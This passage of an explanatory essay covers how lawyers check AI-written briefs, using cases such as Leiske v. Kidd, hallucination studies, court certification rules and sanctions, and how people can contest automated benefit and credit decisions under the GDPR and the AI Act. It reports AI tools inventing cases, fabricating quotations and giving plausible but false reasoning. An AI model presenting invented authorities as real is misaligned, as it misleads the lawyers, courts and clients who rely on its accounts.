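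Knowing an AI's error rate could reasonably change a juror's mind. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. That makes 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so a radiologist who overrules a flag is right about 84 percent of the time. Jurors who hear only about the one bleed the radiologist missed don't learn about the 98 patients who avoided an unnecessary scan or treatment.

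Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering more follow-up scans. He and his colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk. That would reward careful review if hospitals give radiologists enough time for it. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to disclose performance data, which would let radiologists and their lawyers show a jury the products' error rates.

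## How lawyers check AI-written legal work

Lawyers who check an AI-written brief have some advantages over the doctors in these experiments. They can look up most of what a brief relies on in published court decisions, the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and a court can punish a lawyer who files something false. False citations still reach the courts, though, and some errors are much harder to find than an invented case.

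### Four checks

In an invented example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for a brief arguing that an eleven-week delay entitles her client, a buyer, to cancel a contract. The brief cites a 2009 decision and quotes one sentence from it: "A delay of ten weeks is unreasonable." She has four things to check, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The decision exists.
2. The quoted sentence is in it.
3. The decision supports the point. The sentence might come from a passage in which the court describes the buyer's argument before rejecting it.
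4. The decision is still good law and fits the facts. A higher court may have overturned it, or it may concern fresh fruit when her client ordered furniture.

Software is good at the first check, which is whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. A failed lookup is a reason to search further, because no database is complete. The Tenth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Denver, said in a December 2025 ruling that it could not find eleven of the cases cited in one brief on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and suspected that AI had invented them. Two other cases were real but did not reasonably support the points the brief cited them for.

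A program can also do the second check by searching the decision for the quoted words. An exact search rejects genuine quotations that a lawyer has shortened, while a looser one may overlook a missing "not".

The third check takes what Hicks calls a careful read. A language model can help, but not reliably.

For the fourth, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Commercial citators require a subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. The buyer's lawyer cannot use a citator to determine whether a case about fruit should apply to furniture.

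### Leiske v. Kidd

A Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees shows why the third check matters. The plaintiffs' lawyer used AI to revise a brief and filed it on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, but he had left the false statements in place and only removed the quotation marks around them, according to the judge's order of July 1, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

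For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision, so the citation passes the first check, but the decision is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle. The second check, a search for the quoted text, could have caught this error before the quotation marks were removed. After that, somebody could find it only by reading the case.

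The lawyer then insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Vice Chancellor Lori Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate about false citations. She held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty of checking to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that in November the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself. He had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led its internal AI training. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without rechecking the citations. The judge spared the firm because it had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. That seems fair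 to the firm, but its sensible policy did not stop an informed lawyer from skipping his own check.

Other corrections have failed too. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. Masnick (2026) reports on a corrected brief that also contained fake cases. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) advises lawyers to tell the court promptly, file a completely correct version, take full responsibility and explain how the mistake happened. Filing a completely correct version requires rereading every cited case, since a lawyer who missed one false description has probably not checked the others.

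### Error rates of legal research tools

The best-known measurement is *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to AI research tools from the two largest legal publishers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it, so the results cover failures of both the first and third checks. The tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

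If 17 percent of answers are bad, a lawyer who asks ten unrelated questions has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer. Even at 1 percent, a lawyer who asks 30 has a 26 percent chance.

These rates are out of date because the products have changed. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason, but it also describes a newer failure. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant. This one case shows that such errors still happen, but not how often.

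More recent testing is less useful for comparing products. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs that was not independent, because it was run by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The test used real court records, and even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks doesn't say how often. These errors fail the fourth check or go beyond it, and a lookup would not reveal any of them. A law firm choosing a tool would need a separate error rate for each check, because a tool that never invents a case may still describe real ones wrongly.

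Vendors' descriptions of their tools are not a good substitute for checking. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises a review of such claims, which found that most of the vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Lawyers can also misunderstand what a tool does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. Seven fake citations ended up in her side's filings.

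### Counting the cases

The French researcher Damien Charlotin, who wrote that review of vendors, also keeps the most widely cited list of court decisions about AI-invented material. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It covers invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases, but not false citations that no court noticed.

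Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings as of late November 2026. Quarterly cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin, the researcher tracking them, mainly credits better AI models and tools. He also credits greater awareness, according to Henderson (2026) in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

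The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, more than the total for all earlier years, so the fall is from a very high level. Recent quarters will also grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. The list grew by 150 cases between October 12, when Vaquill recorded 2,184, and late November. Only 117 listed decisions date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Britain shows no similar decline. A barrister's tracker of confirmed and suspected cases stood at 76 in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

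Calculating an error rate from these counts would require knowing how many briefs lawyers write with AI. The counts also probably miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones. A judge's clerk can discover an invented case in a minute, but a false description of a real case may go unnoticed unless somebody reads the decision. If better models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the counts could fall faster than the number of false statements in briefs.

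### The Tenth Circuit's rule

On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit published a rule on AI in court filings. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, along with the court's other local rule changes, according to the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules*. Lawyers and people who represent themselves will have to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. According to Henderson, the judges can sanction violators by treating the affected argument as waived, striking the document, deciding or dismissing the appeal, imposing a fine, or making them pay some of the other side's legal fees.

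The September draft was more specific. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that it would require filers to certify that a person had checked that the authorities exist and that the quotations, citations and legal analysis are accurate.

Other courts have taken different approaches. The UNC Law Library describes Florida's rule. A federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has set out requirements in the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes the rule that state judges adopted there. The table compares these rules with the older one that Will applied in Delaware.

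| Rule | What the filer must verify | Checks it clearly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, as reported in November | Cited authorities and quotations | First and second |
| Tenth Circuit, September draft | Existence, quotations, citations and legal analysis | First, second and third |
| Florida | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | First |
| Colorado judge | AI-drafted text is accurate and cited cases are real | First |
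| Connecticut | AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence | First |
| Delaware Rule 11 | Legal arguments have support in existing law, after a reasonable inquiry | First, third and part of the fourth |

Verifying an authority could mean confirming that a case exists, or reading it to see what the court decided. If it only means confirming that the case exists, a lawyer could run a citation lookup and a text search, look over the results, sign the certificate and file the corrected brief from *Leiske*. The draft's reference to legal analysis would prohibit this, so it matters a great deal whether judges read the final rule the same way. Delaware's general rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers a false description of a real case better than most of the newer rules do.

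This supports an argument lawyers have made against special AI rules. InternetUA reports that the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dropped a similar proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. In February 2026, according to Vaquill, the court used those existing rules to fine a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have faced a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

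The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepts that lawyers already have to check their filings, but says the court keeps receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody has checked. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), lawyers had filed eleven documents with invented or misstated law in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma. The judge wrote that courts value trust among advocates, but that "trust must be earned through verification". A specific certificate may help by reminding lawyers of their duty to check at the moment of filing, and a lawyer who has signed one can hardly claim not to have known about that duty.

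Rules that apply only to AI-assisted filings are harder to enforce, because courts can't reliably tell which filings used AI. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of civil complaints in which changing one setting of an AI detector raised the share of a sample flagged as AI-written from about 10 to about 98 percent. Courts can check a citation without knowing who wrote it, so they could run a lookup on every brief. That would automate the first check and leave judges and opposing lawyers more time for the third.

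### Whether sanctions lead to checking

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that sanctions have kept lawyers checking. In Cao's model, inspection is worthwhile when

*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*,

where *g* is how reliably the inspection separates good work from bad, Δ*q* is how much is at stake, and *c* is the cost of inspecting one item. AI raises *c* because its mistakes look like competent work. Fines, malpractice claims and damaged reputations raise Δ*q*, which Cao thinks is enough to make lawyers check.

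Fines alone are probably too small to make checking worth a lawyer's time. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each one, and her time is worth $400 an hour. Checking the brief costs $3,000. The median fine that Vaquill found in US cases involving lawyers is also $3,000. If an unchecked brief has a 20 percent chance of containing a false citation, and somebody notices it half the time, the expected fine is $300. A check that catches 90 percent of errors would therefore save her $270 in fines.

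The other consequences must make up the difference. If the court dismissed a $100,000 appeal each time it found a false citation, the expected loss would be $10,000, far more than the cost of the check. The Tenth Circuit's rule allows that sanction, but the client would bear the loss unless she could recover it from her lawyer.

The chance of being caught also matters, and opposing lawyers don't find every error. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that eight citations in a motion did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or included inaccurate quotations. The judge waited for the other side's response, in which its lawyers flagged one nonexistent quotation.

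Cao's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often lawyers check. Court records are weak evidence against its argument. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, also notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. But lawyers also used AI much more in 2026 than in 2024, and those who checked their briefs properly don't appear in the list. The fall in entries during 2026 is equally weak evidence that sanctions work, because Charlotin attributes it mostly to the technology.

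Some lawyers do not realise that AI output needs checking. Colorado Politics (2026) quotes one whose appeal cited seven nonexistent cases. She asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit decision that supported her argument, and it supplied a plausible name and invented reasoning. She assumed the answer was accurate and never looked at the decisions themselves. A larger fine could have deterred her only if she had heard about it beforehand. People without lawyers are in a similar position, and they account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count. They will also have to sign the Tenth Circuit's certificate, although many cannot afford a commercial citator.

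Sanctions may have more effect on what lawyers do after a mistake comes to light. Vaquill reports that in June 2026 another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they asked to correct the errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

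### When checking costs as much as research

Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland bar association, advises lawyers to treat every AI-written document as a draft from a clerk on their first day, and to check every line, citation and argument. Whether AI still saves time after this checking depends on which part of the work was slow.

Suppose an AI-written brief cites 20 decisions. Software can do most of the first two checks in minutes, but reading the decisions at 20 minutes each takes the lawyer nearly seven hours, whether she or the AI found them. If finding them and drafting the brief herself would have taken another 15 hours, using AI still saves her much of that time. The expert who drafted damage reports with HAIMEDA also saved time overall, although the final review took longer.

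The fourth check can use up that saving. A brief may cite 20 real decisions accurately but leave out the one that defeats the argument. To find it, the lawyer has to search the case law herself, which is the research she hoped to avoid. A lawyer who has handled such cases for years may notice the omission at once and already know most of the 20. A newcomer has to read them all and search for others, so checking takes longest for the lawyers who would benefit most from the help.

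If one of the 20 citations is false, a lawyer who reads only five at random has a 25 percent chance of finding it. She could save more time by asking the AI to give the exact passage behind each claim. She would still have to read the pages around each passage, because the sentence about a ten-week delay might come from an argument that the court went on to reject.

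## How an automated decision can be contested

Opposing lawyers look for false citations because they want to win. When an agency refuses someone food aid, that person rarely has a lawyer and may not know that a program made the decision. To contest it, they have to give reasons against it to someone who can change it.

### What a challenge needs

In an invented example, Rosa applies for a monthly food benefit with an income limit of $2,000. A program refuses her because her recorded income is $2,100. The rules let her deduct the $150 a month she pays for childcare, but nobody entered it. Her true figure is $1,950, so the refusal is wrong. To get it changed, she needs six things:

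| What Rosa needs | What it gives her | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a program decided | A reason to ask what data it used | She assumes that a caseworker considered her whole situation |
| The input record | The figures the program used | She can't see that the deduction is missing |
| The reason | "Income above the limit" | She has to guess which facts to dispute |
| A way to rerun or test the decision | The result with the $150 included | She can't show that the omission mattered |
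| An independent reviewer | Someone who can compare her receipts with the rules | The same office repeats its mistake |
| A remedy | Benefits backdated to her application | She wins the argument but loses months of food aid |

The rerun matters because many errors in a record don't change the decision. If Rosa's recorded income were $2,300, the deduction would reduce it only to $2,150 and the refusal would stand. She can do this calculation by hand, but someone whose credit application was refused using a model with hundreds of inputs needs the company to rerun it.

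Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that the right to have a decision reviewed matters even when a system is accurate. In this view, people accept power as rightful only if they can recognise the rules, follow the reasons and challenge the result. Abiri calls for accessible challenges, impartial review and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. Abiri also cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains them in terms they can understand. A clear and polite letter might therefore persuade Rosa to accept a refusal that is wrong.

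### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision by describing a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation doesn't require anyone to understand the model. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

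Given a program *f* and an applicant's record *x*, the bank looks for a record *x*′ as close to *x* as possible for which *f*(*x*′) is "approve". This resembles a verifier's search for a counterexample to robustness. The bank has to run the model but need not reveal how it works, which protects its trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to give such explanations with every automated decision, favourable or not, without being asked.

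Rosa's counterfactual would be "You would have been approved if your income had been $100 lower." This is a true statement about the program, but it does not reveal the error. Compare her with Claire, who has the same income and no childcare costs:

| | Rosa | Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Income before deductions | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Deduction she is entitled to | $150 | $0 |
| Deduction on record | $0 | $0 |
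| Counterfactual | $100 less income | $100 less income |
| Correct income figure | $1,950 | $2,100 |
| Correct decision | Approve | Refuse |

The program has identical records for the two women, so any explanation computed from those records alone must be the same for both. Rosa might follow the advice and work fewer hours, giving up $100 a month that the rules allow her to keep.

Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual shows people where to look for an error, without claiming that it proves one. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about someone, and a person who knows that income decided the case can check the income figures first. They also recommend giving several counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most useful. If Rosa were told "You would have been approved with a childcare deduction of at least $100", she would probably go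 straight to her receipts. But the program can produce that sentence only if it has a field for childcare and somebody has decided that the change is worth mentioning. Rosa could find the omission more reliably by checking a copy of the input record.

### Testing a refusal against the law

A refusal letter can also give a reason that the law does not recognise. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system for detecting such letters in CalFresh, California's food-assistance program. A language model translates the state's eligibility manual into logical rules, much as Amazon's service does with company policies. It also translates the county's explanation. An SMT solver then checks whether the rules, the explanation, the facts and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, the system lists the provisions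 that conflict.

In one of the researchers' cases, a man in San Diego lived alone and worked part-time at Target. The county counted $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, totaling $2,678.41. This was above the $2,082 limit the researchers used, so the solver found the county's explanation consistent with the law. When they changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a conflict and identified the provision on gross income.

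They tested the system in the same way on 50 real hearing decisions, ten each about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They treated every original explanation as consistent with the law and made an inconsistent copy of each by reversing the outcome. The system classified 98 of the 100 versions correctly, and both mistakes were in cases about student status.

It was less precise about which provisions were involved. The researchers scored its lists of provisions using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect list. Scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The researchers report that the lists consistently included the expected provision. If so, about two of every three provisions listed in the income cases did not belong.

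The 98 percent result is weak evidence of how the method would handle errors that real agencies make, because the researchers created every violation themselves. A letter that approves someone because her income is too high contradicts itself, and most readers would notice. The paper concludes that the method reveals violations even when explanations seem reasonable to human readers, but no readers took part in the study. A harder test would use explanations that hearing judges had rejected.

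The system would probably approve Rosa's letter. An income of $2,100 is above the limit, so the reason, the recorded facts and the outcome are consistent. The researchers took their facts from hearing records, which include the claimant's testimony, so the $150 would enter the system only after Rosa raised it. Even then, the system might miss the error, because it retrieves the provisions that the explanation invokes, and a letter about gross income doesn't mention childcare. It seems better suited to finding letters that apply the wrong rule. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla add that a conflict shows that the justification is faulty, not necessarily that the decision is wrong.

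### What EU law requires

In Europe, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

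When an automated decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain safeguards. A European benefits agency would probably rely on such a law, so a claimant like Rosa would have to look in that law for her right of appeal.

The word "solely" also narrows the protection. If a caseworker genuinely considers each refusal, Article 22 does not apply. Wachter and colleagues describe four ways in which an organisation could respond to a challenge:

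- A person decides the case afresh without the program.
- A person decides again, taking the program's assessment into account.
- A person checks the data and the program decides again.
- The program runs again without anyone's involvement.

The first two produce a human decision, so Article 22 no longer protects the claimant against the new result. For Rosa, correcting the record and rerunning the program would be enough. Rerunning it would not help someone who disputes what the rule means, because the program would apply the same interpretation again.

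The leading ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad credit risk. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and gave her a score that contradicted the decision by showing very good credit standing.

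An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that CK could check all this.

The EU court chose a simpler standard, under which CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The ruling establishes a binding right to an explanation under the GDPR. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no such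 right.

The court treated the accuracy of the data separately. People can check it by using their general right to a copy of their personal data, which is also in Article 15 of the GDPR. Rosa would need to use both this right and her right to an explanation. The explanation would direct her to her income, and the copy of her data would show that the deduction was missing.

The ruling also prevents companies from refusing all information by calling it a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person can see. An Austrian law that generally excluded access in such cases is therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This is a sensible compromise, because someone independent can check whether the explanation matches the real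 calculation even if CK never sees the formula. But it works only if the authority has the expertise, and the court in Vienna had to appoint an expert.

An Austrian court had already ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The EU ruling came more than five years later, which is longer than most people would pursue a €10 phone contract. Even then, the national court still had to decide the dispute, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

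### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions that are not solely automated, such as when a caseworker refuses someone after reading an AI risk score. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

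The start date of the right in Article 86 is unclear. Sozialministerium (2025), the Austrian social affairs ministry, told consumers that the right would apply from August 2, 2026, when the rules that define high-risk systems were also due to start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed those rules to December 2, 2027, for the systems that Article 86 covers, but did not change Article 86 itself. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in the chapter on market surveillance, and the amended *Article 113* still sets August 2, 2026, as the start date for everything it does not list separately.

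Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which doesn't apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the right already exists, while an agency could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists both dates but doesn't discuss this conflict. Unless a court resolves it sooner, claimants can't rely on the right with confidence until December 2027.

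The Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so the Act might never cover a program that simply compares Rosa's income with a limit. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a commentary arguing that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems right for fully automated refusals, but Article 86 could still matter when a person makes the final decision.

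### When computer records become evidence

A challenge can end up in court, where a judge has to decide how far to trust the computer's output. British courts got this badly wrong with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because Horizon showed money missing from their branches. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in May 2024.

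English law made these cases harder to defend. Before 1999, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records that could have provided that evidence, so a defendant had to know what to ask for and then persuade the two organisations to hand it over.

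Another problem with the presumption is that software can be very reliable overall and still often be wrong in the cases that reach court. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches and its software is right for 99.9 percent of them in a given year, so it shows a false shortfall at ten. If staff steal from another 20, and prosecutors bring only these 30 cases to court, a third of the cases are against people who did nothing wrong.

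In January 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. One difficulty is deciding which kinds of computer evidence a change should cover. A court may need proof that accounting software works, but requiring the same proof for every text message and digital photograph would slow down many trials for little benefit.

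A committee of the US federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would require a party relying on a machine's output to show that the output is reliable. Federal courts already require a human expert's testimony to be based on enough facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. Reliable application to the case matters because software that is reliable in general may still have failed on the occasion in dispute.

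The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not yet law and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 1, 2027. It would also apply only in federal courts. Rosa would challenge her refusal at a state administrative hearing, where the rules of evidence are usually looser.

### Whether human review changes the result

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2018 that private Medicare insurers overturned 75 percent of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016, but only about 1 percent of denials were appealed. These figures cover every kind of denial, so they do not measure how often automated denials are wrong.

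The 75 percent reversal rate also can't be applied to the 99 percent of denials that nobody appealed, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor who helps them. The figures show only that insurers reversed about 0.75 percent of all denials. The error rate among unappealed denials could be much lower than 75 percent, but nobody can calculate it from appeals.

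A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. If an agency changes 2 percent of the decisions people contest, the program may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions even when they are wrong, much as doctors often followed wrong AI advice. The agency could find out which by including some deliberately wrong decisions among the cases they review.

Independence matters most when the dispute is about the rule. In the San Diego case, the claimant did not dispute the county's figures but said he had been told that his unemployment benefits would not count as income. The judge found that they did count and upheld the county's decision. Review did not change the result, but the claimant got an answer from someone outside the county office that had stopped his benefits.

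### Who has to do the contesting

Critics object that a right to contest leaves the work of finding errors to the people least able to do it. Rosa has to understand the letter, request her data, find the missing deduction, collect receipts and attend a hearing while she is short of money for food. The agency made the mistake and could correct it with much less effort.

Mansi and Riedl (2025) give evidence for this objection from American healthcare in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*. They examined 12 entries about lawsuits and 19 reports of harm, and found that most of the systems made decisions about elderly, disabled or mentally ill people. State agencies used the systems to cut care, and insurers used them to refuse treatment that patients' doctors had prescribed. The patients who sued needed lawyers or advocacy groups. Judges often stopped the state systems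 fairly quickly, but private insurers' systems stayed in use longer.

The sample is small, and two of the lawsuits appear twice because the researchers combined two databases. Lawsuits also provide little evidence about people who never complained, who are central to the objection. If an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people and 5 percent contest the refusal, 950 do not. If reviewers correct 80 percent of the contested cases, only 40 people get their benefits. Correcting every contested case would help ten more people, while raising the share who contest to 10 percent would help 40 more at the same correction rate.

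One response is to make decisions easier to contest. Mansi and Riedl propose tools for patients' lawyers, who can use what they learn in one case to help the next client. They also want the law to hold insurers, developers and other organisations responsible for harm, which would give them a reason to find errors before patients do. Sending counterfactuals automatically would also help, especially if each letter included the data behind it.

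Agencies can also make the wait easier by continuing benefits until the ruling. The man in San Diego asked for a hearing six days after the county's notice and kept his benefits in the meantime. This mattered because he waited more than ten weeks for the hearing. However, he accepted that he might have to repay the money if he lost, which could deter others. The arrangement would not help Rosa, because she is a new applicant and has no benefits to continue.

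A more demanding reply is that agencies should look for errors themselves. An agency could review a random sample of refusals each month, including those that nobody contested. This would let it estimate its error rate, which it cannot do from appeals. The reviewers would have to contact the applicants, though, because a file can omit relevant facts, just as Rosa's does not show that she pays for childcare.

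Her right to contest would remain necessary even with good internal checks, because she knows something the agency doesn't. If her challenge succeeds and the agency finds that its online form never asked about childcare, it could contact everyone it refused for being less than $150 over the limit. If the same omission caused 600 of the 1,000 wrong refusals, one successful challenge could lead to 600 corrections.
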